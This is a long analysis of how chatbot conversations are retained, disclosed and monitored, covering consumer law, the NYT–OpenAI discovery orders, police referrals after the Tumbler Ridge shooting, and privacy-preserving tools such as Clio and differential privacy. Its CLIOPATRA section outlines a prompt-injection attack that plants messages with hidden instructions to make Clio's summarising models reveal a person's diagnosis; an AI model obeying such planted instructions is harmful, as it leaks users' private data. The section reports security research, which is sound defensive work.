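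The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers false statements and misleading omissions. A company breaks it by leaving out, hiding or obscuring information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision, if this is likely to change the decision. Under the European Commission's guidance, continuing to use a free service counts as such a decision. The rules apply even if users pay nothing or the provider has a legitimate interest under the GDPR.

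Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has applied these rules to data. In 2017 it fined WhatsApp €3 million for leading users to believe they had to agree to share data with Facebook or lose the service. In 2018 it fined Facebook €10 million, partly for stressing that the service was free without making clear enough how it would profit from users' data. The Italian courts later upheld that part of the Facebook decision but annulled the rest.

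The WhatsApp case is a useful guide to consent screens. A chatbot provider may ask users to accept new terms, but it shouldn't let them think this includes agreeing to training when a switch on the same screen would let them refuse. Hidden opt-outs carry a similar risk. An authority could find that DeepSeek, with its unclear opt-out, and xAI, with its little-seen exception for ratings, both fail to give users information they need when they decide.

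Broad licences come under a different law, the Unfair Contract Terms Directive. A standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. Companies must write their terms in plain language, and courts resolve any doubt in the consumer's favour. A term may also be unfair if it lets a company change the contract without a valid reason stated in the contract.

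In 2018, the French consumer association UFC-Que Choisir persuaded a Paris court to strike out more than 250 clauses in Twitter's terms, including a wide licence over users' posts. Twitter is now X, and its licence over Grok chats could face the same challenge. The French ruling relied partly on copyright law and dealt with posts that people had chosen to publish. A licence over private conversations should be harder to defend, because users have more to lose. An unfair term does not bind users, but striking it out doesn't remove what a model has already learned from their conversations.

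Consumer associations can bring such cases without waiting for an injured user to come forward. In 2022, the Court of Justice allowed them to sue over data-protection breaches as well, in a case between Meta and Germany's federation of consumer organisations. A consumer group also brought the unsuccessful case in Cologne to stop Meta from training on public posts, relying mainly on data-protection law rather than the rules against misleading practices.

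### A promise not to train, then a thumbs-down

Suppose an invented provider, Heron, writes "We never train on your chats" on its sign-up page. A help page adds that rating a reply counts as permission to train on the chat. Dana gives a thumbs-down to a bad answer about her debts, and Heron trains its next model on the whole conversation.

The FTC would have a strong deception case because Heron's promise was explicit and false, and people who discuss their finances with a chatbot would plausibly care about it. Heron might reply that anyone who complains expects the company to look at the complaint. That is reasonable for the sentence about debt, but much less so for the rest of the conversation, and someone who expects Heron to look at a complaint doesn't necessarily expect it to train on it. An unfairness case would be harder because the injury to Dana is difficult to measure, although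 the FTC can add up small injuries to many people. A wiretap claim would probably fail because Dana sent her messages to Heron.

In Europe, an authority could treat the sign-up promise as a false statement and the missing exception as a misleading omission. The outcome changes with where and how Heron discloses the exception:

| What Heron tells users | Likely result under consumer law |
|---|---|
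| "We never train on your chats", with no exception anywhere | Unlawful in both the US and the EU |
| The same promise, with the exception on a help page | Probably unlawful in both, since the small print contradicts the promise |
| "We don't train on your chats unless you rate a reply", beside the promise and the opt-out | Probably lawful in the US; riskier in the EU if users have forgotten it by the time they click |
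| A short notice next to the thumbs, covering the whole conversation | Probably lawful in both |
| A question after the click, with "no" as easy to choose as "yes" | Safest in both |

Using Dana's conversation only to train a safety classifier would not excuse Heron in the first two cases, because it promised never to train on chats, and that includes training a classifier. If Heron wants to keep that option, it has to make a narrower promise, for example that it does not use chats to train its chatbot but may use flagged ones to detect misuse.

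## What obliges providers to keep conversations or hand them over?

If Heron promised to delete every chat after a day, consumer law would hold it to that promise, but Heron might still have to break it. Some laws require providers to record or report certain things, a court can order them to stop deleting, and the police can demand a conversation or receive one without asking. Christakis, in the second part of the study (June 2026), argues that the features that make chatbots useful, such as memory and logging, also create records that courts, police and hackers can reach. No special right protects those records. A user's exposure depends mostly on what the provider chooses to keep and what the user types.

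### What the EU's AI Act requires

The strictest logging duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to high-risk systems, not to ordinary chatbots. High-risk systems are mainly AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and marking exams, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after release and check how customers use it. Providers and businesses that use the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The Act refers to events, not full transcripts, but a chatbot's prompts and replies may be the only record that shows what went wrong.

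The provider of a high-risk system must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as people use it (post-market monitoring). It must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.

Most of these rules were due to start in August 2026, but amendments adopted that year moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Agathe's question about alcohol does not make ChatGPT a high-risk system, because OpenAI does not offer it for a listed purpose. But if her employer used ChatGPT to rank job applicants, the employer could become the provider of a high-risk system.

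Two other parts of the Act do apply to ordinary chatbots. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, which doesn't require storing conversations. The other part covers the models that chatbots run on. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a level that the leading chatbots' models have passed. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and track, document and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

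The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to monitor their most capable models after release. The Code's examples of how to do this include collecting feedback from users, offering anonymous reporting channels, paying people who find faults, watching public forums, and "privacy-preserving logging" of inputs and outputs. A thumbs-down can therefore count as safety monitoring under the Code, but the listed methods are only examples and a developer may choose others.

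The Code is more specific about incidents. Signatories must send a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. They must also keep the documentation for at least five years. That documentation might include the conversation that led to the incident, but neither the Code nor the AI Act requires providers to keep every consumer chat in case one becomes relevant.

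### Child abuse material and suicidal users

American law imposes a clearer duty to preserve data about child sexual abuse material. A provider that learns of apparent material of this kind on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and, since 2024, preserve the contents of the report for a year, up from 90 days. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report and $1 million for later ones.

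The law expressly states that providers do not have to search for such material. If Congress ordered companies to search, courts might treat them as agents of the government, and the constitutional limits on police searches could then apply to each scan. OpenAI therefore scans uploaded images voluntarily, but it must report any such material it finds.

New York and California have gone further for companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user. Their laws differ in several ways.

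| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Chatbots covered | Those that remember past chats, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a personal dialogue | Those that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship |
| Duty towards suicidal users | Make reasonable efforts to detect them and refer them to crisis services | Have a protocol against suicide-related content and refer them to crisis services |
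| Reports to the state | None | Yearly number of referrals and the protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, without personal data, from July 2027 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

Baker McKenzie, a law firm, considers New York's definition narrower than California's because it depends on the chatbot's design and specific features. California's definition could well include ChatGPT, since many people use it for company and its exception for productivity tools covers only chatbots used for nothing else. California also requires a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI, as *AI chatbots face rising legal and legislative scrutiny* (2026) explains. Other states may follow. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, discusses two bills introduced there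 in the last session.

Only New York's law directly requires detection, but California's implies it by requiring providers to describe their detection protocols in the yearly report. Neither law requires providers to store conversations or call the police. A provider could produce the figure California requires by keeping a running count of referral messages, but it would need some example conversations to measure how often its classifier is wrong. The classifier's legal basis under the GDPR is uncertain, so the provider of a companion chatbot may have to run a check in New York that it would struggle to justify in the EU.

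### The order to keep deleted chats

American courts can require much more than these statutes do. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must suspend the routine deletion of anything that may be relevant, and a judge can punish it if evidence disappears.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train their models and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Other publishers, including the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and Ziff Davis, have since joined the litigation (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The conversation logs matter because they could show how often ChatGPT has given users the publishers' text.

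On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered people on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise or Edu plans. If a covered user deleted a chat that summer, it disappeared from their account, but OpenAI could no longer erase its own copy within 30 days.

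OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad and broke its commitments to users. In June, the presiding judge, Sidney Stein, left it in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is a reason to suspect that deleted chats contain more evidence than others, but a weaker reason to keep every user's deleted chats, including those about unrelated matters such as a divorce or a rash.

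The two sides later agreed to end the order, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved their agreement in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). From 26 September 2025, OpenAI could delete new chats normally. It still had to keep what it had already preserved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 website domains, most of them apparently news sites, wherever the users were.

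In October 2025, OpenAI described the remaining data as a limited set from April to September that year. Only a small legal and security team could open it, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI could therefore erase Agathe's deleted chats from that summer, but had to keep Dana's.

Releasing the European data from the order also meant that no court had to decide the difficult question of whether OpenAI had broken European law by complying. The GDPR recognises foreign demands for personal data only if they rest on an international agreement or the transfer is lawful on some other ground. While the order was in force, OpenAI told European users only that it was complying because it had to follow the law.

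### From 20 million conversations to 108 million

The publishers also wanted to examine conversations, and OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion. They later asked for 120 million and agreed to start with 20 million, the number OpenAI had proposed. The 20 million were a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025).

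OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that might contain the publishers' articles. The publishers refused, and in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample without users' identities. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he found Wang had given enough weight to privacy, because the sample was limited, OpenAI was removing identifying details and a protective order restricted the use of the data.

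Stein also compared ChatGPT users with people whose phone calls the government had wiretapped. He thought the users had a weaker privacy interest, because they had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of its business. The first reason is a little hard on users, since nobody can use ChatGPT without sending it messages. The second suggests that the more providers keep for their own purposes, the less convincing their privacy objections become. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, made a similar criticism in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, saying that a company that cared about privacy would not have collected so much.

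OpenAI delivered the sample in December with 19 billion redactions, or about a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. Thorough redaction protects users, but it can also remove what the reader is looking for, which here included the publishers' names and web addresses.

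On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. They predate a filter that the company introduced to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the parties were to discuss privacy safeguards in a confidential settlement conference. With the first 20 million, the total is 108 million, the figure Christakis gives.

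The 88 million conversations appear to come from two collections, of 78 million and 10 million, that the News Plaintiffs (2026) described in a later court filing. OpenAI had removed identifying details from both for an internal project called Giraffe, which tested whether its models repeated text from their training data. The larger collection already existed in June 2023. A provider that copies conversations to look for a fault may therefore create evidence that an opponent can demand years later. Removing identifying details protects users, but also makes it easier for a judge to order the provider to hand over the copy.

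### Accusations of missing evidence

In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it misled the court for two years about its ability to search its logs, and that it destroyed virtually all its API logs and billions of ChatGPT conversations after the lawsuit began. They say it kept deleting data even after the May 2025 order, and lost about 5% of the conversations already chosen for the sample. They want the judge to stop OpenAI from using the sample in its defence, and to tell the jury that complete logs would have shown substantial copying.

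These are one side's allegations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* presents the dispute as an attack on its users' privacy and says the company complied with the ruling on the 20 million chats. Its list of developments, which runs to the end of October 2026, includes no decision on the request for sanctions.

Users had deleted some of the billions of missing conversations themselves or had held them with chat history switched off, and OpenAI had told these users it would erase the chats. If the court decides that OpenAI should have started keeping these chats in December 2023, a provider facing a lawsuit would have to stop deleting chats as promised long before a judge ordered it to. It could hardly tell users in advance which deletion promises it would be able to keep.

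The sample has been useful to OpenAI. Its expert found 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That count may be too low, because the redacted names and web addresses that the publishers complain about make copies harder to find, and an exact-match count would miss close paraphrases. The publishers also argue that the substitutions left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up articles on the web.

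In September 2026, both sides asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, an American exception to copyright. He accepted 56 briefs from outside organisations on 6 November and had not yet ruled by 11 November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

### Can a conversation with a chatbot be privileged?

Most people will never be part of a random sample in a copyright case, but Christakis warns that an opponent can also demand someone's chats in an ordinary dispute over a divorce, a job or a business, in both Europe and the United States. If Agathe and her former husband were still arguing about money, his lawyer could ask the court to make her produce relevant messages from her own chat history, which would not require OpenAI's cooperation.

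If she had told a lawyer the same things, legal privilege would normally have protected them. American courts recognise no such privilege for conversations with chatbots. They do protect work product, meaning material someone prepares for a lawsuit, but two rulings from February 2026 differ on whether using a chatbot forfeits that protection.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a man charged with fraud used Claude to work on his defence, then passed the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that the documents were neither privileged nor work product, because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, and the man's lawyers had not asked him to do the work. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing her former employer without a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare, and a judge in Michigan refused to make her hand over the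 material. He regarded ChatGPT as a tool, not a person, so typing into it did not amount to showing her preparation to the other side.

Christakis considers the rulings conflicting and the question unsettled. The facts explain some of the difference, since Warner represented herself and Heppner acted without instructions from his lawyer. But the judges also disagreed about the provider. Under Rakoff's reasoning, a privacy policy that lets a company read and share conversations could weaken users' position in court, which gives them another reason to care about human review and retention. Even if the approach in *Warner* prevails, it protects only the user's own preparation and creates no privilege over the provider's records.

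### What the police can demand and what providers can volunteer

The police can compel a provider to hand over records with a subpoena, a court order or a warrant, depending on which records they want. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, American authorities can also require a provider to preserve an account's records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they obtain the legal papers. No judge has to approve the request. Christakis points out that such requests can lead a provider to keep deleted and temporary chats without the user knowing.

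Christakis also expects a new kind of demand, the reverse-prompt warrant. Police would use it to identify everyone who had typed a particular question, rather than to obtain a known suspect's chats. If the question were about an untraceable poison, police would also get the names of innocent people, such as novelists doing research. It is uncertain whether courts will allow this. The nearest comparison is the dispute over geofence warrants, which police use to identify every phone that was near a crime.

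A provider can also go to the police without being asked. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids communications services from giving the contents of messages to the government, but a provider may, but need not, disclose relevant messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that disclosure cannot wait. Congress wrote the Act with email and messaging in mind. Christakis finds that companies reveal almost nothing publicly about the criteria they apply to chatbots, the number of cases or the error rates.

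In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is unclear whether this applies when a user writes only to a chatbot and publishes nothing. If it does, the provider would have a firmer legal basis for telling the police than its own interest in fighting crime.

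### Tumbler Ridge, Florida and Strasbourg

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia who had been describing gun violence, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). Human reviewers considered whether to ban the user and contact the police. The Tyee (2026) reports that roughly a dozen employees knew about the account and that some wanted to call the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not report it. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which its rules required for a referral.

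On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that after police named the shooter, the company found a second account that its systems had missed.

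The monitoring had worked the first time, when a classifier flagged one account among hundreds of millions and people read the conversations and took them seriously. More scanning or longer storage would not have changed their decision. The ban may even have made things worse in one respect, because OpenAI lost track of a user it was already worried about.

The suspect in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, had asked ChatGPT about guns and mass shootings. Students, journalists and frightened parents also ask such questions, so they are much weaker evidence of a plan than the flagged chats in British Columbia. OpenAI identified the account only after the attack and then gave the information to the police. Florida's attorney general has since opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI.

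Christakis's third case, an armed police call-out in Strasbourg, supports the other side of the argument because it shows how forceful the response to a chatbot conversation can be.

### How OpenAI and Canada responded

OpenAI's old policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" for a referral, as quoted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical post by the American law firm Edelson. After the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would change its thresholds so that a similar case would lead to a referral, eWeek reports. It also promised direct contact points for the Canadian authorities and better detection of banned users who return.

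Canadian law had left the decision to OpenAI. The federal privacy act for businesses lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but does not require it to. A researcher in AI governance at Simon Fraser University argued in The Tyee that Canada had no legal framework for deciding who is responsible when an AI company holds information that could prevent violence.

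Two weeks after the shooting, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) called for immediate action to include chatbots in planned legislation on harmful online content. By early March, ministers were openly discussing regulation. The Logic (2026) reported advocates' warnings that new rules meant to prevent violence could expose Canadians' intimate conversations. The Law Bytes Podcast's *The Privacy and Surveillance Risks of AI Chatbot Reporting to Police* (2026) discussed the same concern.

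Regulators can do some of the checks a safety law needs without reading users' conversations. For *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), researchers posed as users in May and June 2026 and tested four chatbots against harms that Canada's online safety law addresses. Roughly one in three of their attempts got a chatbot to produce harmful content or help with it. Claude refused every version of one request that Gemini answered. A regulator could repeat such tests, but they would not identify a user planning an attack.

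### Missed threats and false alarms

Tumbler Ridge is a strong argument for lowering the reporting threshold when people have read the conversations and some of them think the police should know. OpenAI could judge the danger only from what the user had typed, while the police could have compared it with other information, such as earlier complaints or access to guns. Requiring an "imminent" plan also suits attacks expected within days, but this one came eight months after OpenAI banned the user.

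The number of other people a lower threshold would affect is harder to estimate. This account is famous because of what its owner did later, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many equally alarming accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. Few people would object to the police visiting ten such users if one of them went on to attack someone, but if the figure were one in 10,000, the police would visit 9,999 people who were writing fiction, venting or ill. Most flags for rare harms are false, so the second figure may well be closer to the truth for cases that only software has checked. Human review should improve the odds, but no published results show whether it does or by how much.

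In a statement quoted by Edelson, OpenAI argued that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. A company that would rather not report its customers has an interest in saying this, but the argument is reasonable. Though distress is a much smaller harm than death, it would affect many more people, and an armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis can turn dangerous. Frequent referrals could also discourage people from telling a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts, leaving it fewer chances to direct them to the crisis services that New York and California want them to reach.

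The most defensible rule would let providers refer users to the police when trained reviewers find a serious threat, even without a clear date or target, but not on the basis of a classifier alone. In less certain cases, a provider could consult a threat-assessment specialist or contact a crisis team instead of armed officers. Providers should publish how many users they report, and the police should tell them how many reports proved useful. Without these figures, providers will probably adjust their thresholds after each scandal, reporting more users after a missed attack and fewer after a wrongful raid.

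None of this requires keeping everyone's conversations for longer. OpenAI needed the records of one banned account to explain in February 2026 what it had seen the previous June. A provider could keep the few conversations that its reviewers consider dangerous and delete the rest on the normal schedule.

Another option is for the provider never to have a readable copy. On 13 May 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it cannot read what users write to its AI, because the messages are processed on hardware that Meta built so that it could not see inside. Christakis regards it as the first mass-market chatbot to enforce confidentiality by design. Meta would have little to give litigants or police who demanded those chats, but its staff also could not have noticed the Tumbler Ridge messages if they had been sent in this mode.

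## Can misuse be monitored without people reading stored conversations?

Meta's WhatsApp mode is the strictest of several ways to keep people from reading chats. Providers can also summarise conversations in bulk, add random noise to the results, remove names, limit which staff can open a record, or leave the record with the customer. Software can detect some misuse under all of these methods, but it also wrongly flags some users, and correcting those mistakes usually requires someone to read what they wrote.

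### Clio: summaries instead of conversations

Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. *Clio*, the 2024 paper on the system, describes a process that comes down to five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants help with. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
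2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
3. Clio drops any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

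Clio might summarise Agathe's question as "asks whether alcohol is safe with an antidepressant" and group it with hundreds of similar ones. An analyst would see the group's description and size, but nothing about her divorce or her sister's wedding. Anthropic's computers would still need the full text of her conversation when the analysis runs. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so Clio is cheap enough to use widely.

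To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated almost 20,000 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Artificial chats are probably easier to sort than real ones, which often wander between subjects. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. The test was too small to rule out rare leaks in a system that processes millions of conversations.

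### The misuse Clio found

Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play. In a third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude.

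Anthropic also used Clio to find faults in its safety classifiers. It had Claude score conversations for how worrying they seemed, then looked for groups of conversations where the scores and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The false alarms over CVs resemble the case of the recruiter who complained of losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in candidates' CVs.

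Clio is much less useful for rare harms. A single user planning an attack would not form a group, and according to the paper, Clio cannot prove that a type of misuse is absent. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of the 250,000 conversations the company analysed from one week contained requests that broke its election rules. That is about five conversations, so such requests are rare, but five is too few for a precise rate.

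The wording of researchers' questions can also distort the results. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR design their own studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong. The company withheld one set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

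### When results lead back to an account

Anthropic runs a different version of Clio for safety work, and this version lacks some of the protections that make the research version private.

| | Research version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups | Clio drops them | Clio keeps them |
| Final check for private details | Yes | No |
| Link to accounts | None | Authorised staff can trace results to accounts |
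| Reading of conversations | None | A few authorised staff read flagged ones |

Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes both versions to users. The difference matters because the spam network and the other cases came from safety work. These cases show that grouping conversations helps find misuse, but they don't show that a provider can catch offenders with all the privacy protections switched on. If the research version happens to reveal rule-breaking, Anthropic's safety team receives only the grouped results.

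Anthropic does not automatically ban an account just because Clio placed its conversations in a suspicious group, since such a group can include innocent users. The safety version of Clio reduces how many conversations staff read and helps them choose which ones, but a person still reads some before the company acts.

### Can an outsider make Clio reveal a secret?

Clio's privacy depends on language models following their instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose an attacker knows Agathe's age and one of her symptoms and wants to learn her diagnosis. Suppose also that Clio drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations. The attacker sends Claude 49 nearly identical messages that mention her age and symptom. Each message also contains hidden instructions telling Clio's models to include the diagnosis in the group's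 description. If Clio groups Agathe's conversation with these 49, the group is large enough to keep, and its description may reveal her diagnosis.

The team tested the attack on its own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats mixed with real ones from WildChat. An attacker who knew only a person's age, sex and one symptom could extract the disease from up to 65% of the target chats, and was almost always right when confident. The model that checks descriptions for private details missed major leaks. The attack worked on fewer targets when Clio analysed more conversations at once.

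Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told the team it was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio. Before publishing the research pilot's results, it gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit to try to identify users. They identified nobody, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical because it announces a study's dates only afterwards, and the planted messages would have to be selected by random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher on the project, or an acquaintance, could know the study's design in advance.

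Random sampling is Anthropic's better argument. If a study covers one in every 1,000 conversations, the attacker has to plant about 49,000 messages for 49 to be included. Even then, the study has only a 0.1% chance of including the conversation in which Agathe mentioned her diagnosis, and the attacker cannot improve those odds. Attacks on a chosen person should therefore rarely work against published studies, but this protection would weaken if Anthropic analysed a larger share of its traffic.

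### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on a model's obedience. It requires the results of an analysis to be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data are included. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one person, M a procedure with some randomness in it, and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

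Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. With ε at 0.1, including Agathe's data can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely. With ε at 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and with ε at 5 it is 148 times, which gives little protection. Many systems use a slightly weaker version that adds a tiny number, δ, to the right-hand side.

The usual way to do this is to add random noise. Suppose 5,000 people asked about alcohol and antidepressants last week, and the provider counts each of them once. With an ε of 0.1, the standard method moves the published count up or down by an average of 10. That is an error of only 0.2%, but it hides whether Agathe was one of the 5,000. If only five people had asked about a particular poison, the same noise would make the count useless.

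In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to chat summaries at Google. Urania groups conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise when it chooses the centres of the groups and counts their members. In each large group, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each conversation in a sample. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the group's description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation. Instructions hidden in a planted message could still mislead the model that picks keywords, but they could not break the privacy guarantee.

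These protections make the summaries less detailed. A list of about 200 keywords, the size Liu, Cohen and colleagues aimed for with two of their methods, cannot describe everything people discuss, and a new kind of fraud may have no suitable keyword. Small groups of conversations disappear, and noise can make an empty group look large enough to keep. Urania then gives the empty group random keywords, and the final report describes a topic that nobody raised. The team still found that the summaries remained meaningful when it compared them with those from a simplified copy of Clio.

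Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person. If ε is 0.5 per conversation, any one conversation can make a result at most about 1.6 times as likely. For someone with 20 conversations, that limit rises to about 22,000 times. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) solves this by capping each user's total influence before adding noise. Its system measures only topics chosen in advance, which makes results easier to compare from month to month but prevents it from discovering new topics. Razeghi tested it on consumer complaints and on product and restaurant reviews, so its accuracy on chatbot conversations is still unknown.

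### Why a differentially private result cannot name an offender

Suppose a differentially private system could produce the result "this account belongs to a fraudster". By definition, that result must be almost as likely without the fraudster's messages as with them. If the system would have a 0.1% chance of naming the account without any messages from it, the formula limits how often it can name the account when the messages are there:

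| ε | Highest possible chance of catching the fraudster |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 15% |

Catching 95% of fraudsters at the same false-alarm rate would require an ε of at least 6.9. At that level, one person's messages can make a result 950 times as likely, so the guarantee provides very little privacy. Better engineering cannot solve this, because identifying one offender requires a result that depends heavily on that person's data.

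Differential privacy can still reveal a campaign that uses thousands of accounts, since it limits the influence of each account, not their combined influence. It could show that requests for scam messages doubled in a month, so the provider would know where to look. It also works for measuring a model's failures, such as how often it flatters people, because nobody needs to know who the users were. But in both Urania and Razeghi's system, the noise protects users only from people who see the results, and the provider still holds the conversations while the analysis runs.

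### Redaction

Redaction removes names, addresses and similar details before someone reads a conversation. OpenAI does this with its Privacy Filter before contractors grade ChatGPT's replies. In *Privacy Designed With Intelligence*, OpenAI claims the filter recognises more kinds of personal information than standard tools and can distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details.

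Even a very accurate filter can miss identifying details in many conversations. If it catches 98% of identifiers and a conversation contains 10, there is an 18% chance that at least one remains, assuming the errors are independent. At 95%, the chance is 40%. A filter's error rate per conversation is therefore more informative than its error rate per identifier. Neither rate covers indirect clues like those in Agathe's message, which contains no names but could identify her to a colleague.

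Redaction can also remove evidence of misuse. If a user lists a woman's address, workplace and car and asks when she is likely to be alone, those details make the request alarming. Anthropic's rules forbid using Claude to target or track people, and its researchers suspect this is why the classifiers flagged so many CVs, which are full of personal details. A provider should therefore run its classifiers on the original text and redact only the copy that a person reads. This hides the user's identity from most reviewers, but the provider keeps the original and can restore the name if it decides to act.

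### Restricted access and customer-held keys

Access controls still allow people to read some conversations, but are meant to keep such access rare and visible. In June 2026, Anthropic described controls of this kind for its 30-day logs. Blocking exports stops a reviewer from taking away thousands of chats, though the reviewer could still remember one or photograph the screen. Access is also recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter, which doesn't prevent improper reading but allows an auditor who checks the log to discover it later. Eligible customers can also see a record of when Anthropic accessed their data.

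These customers can also choose to hold the encryption keys. A thief who copied the stored conversations could not read them without the key, and a customer could lock Anthropic out by withdrawing it. But the monitoring software has to decrypt the text to analyse it, so customer-held keys give less protection against whoever controls that software while it has permission to use the key.

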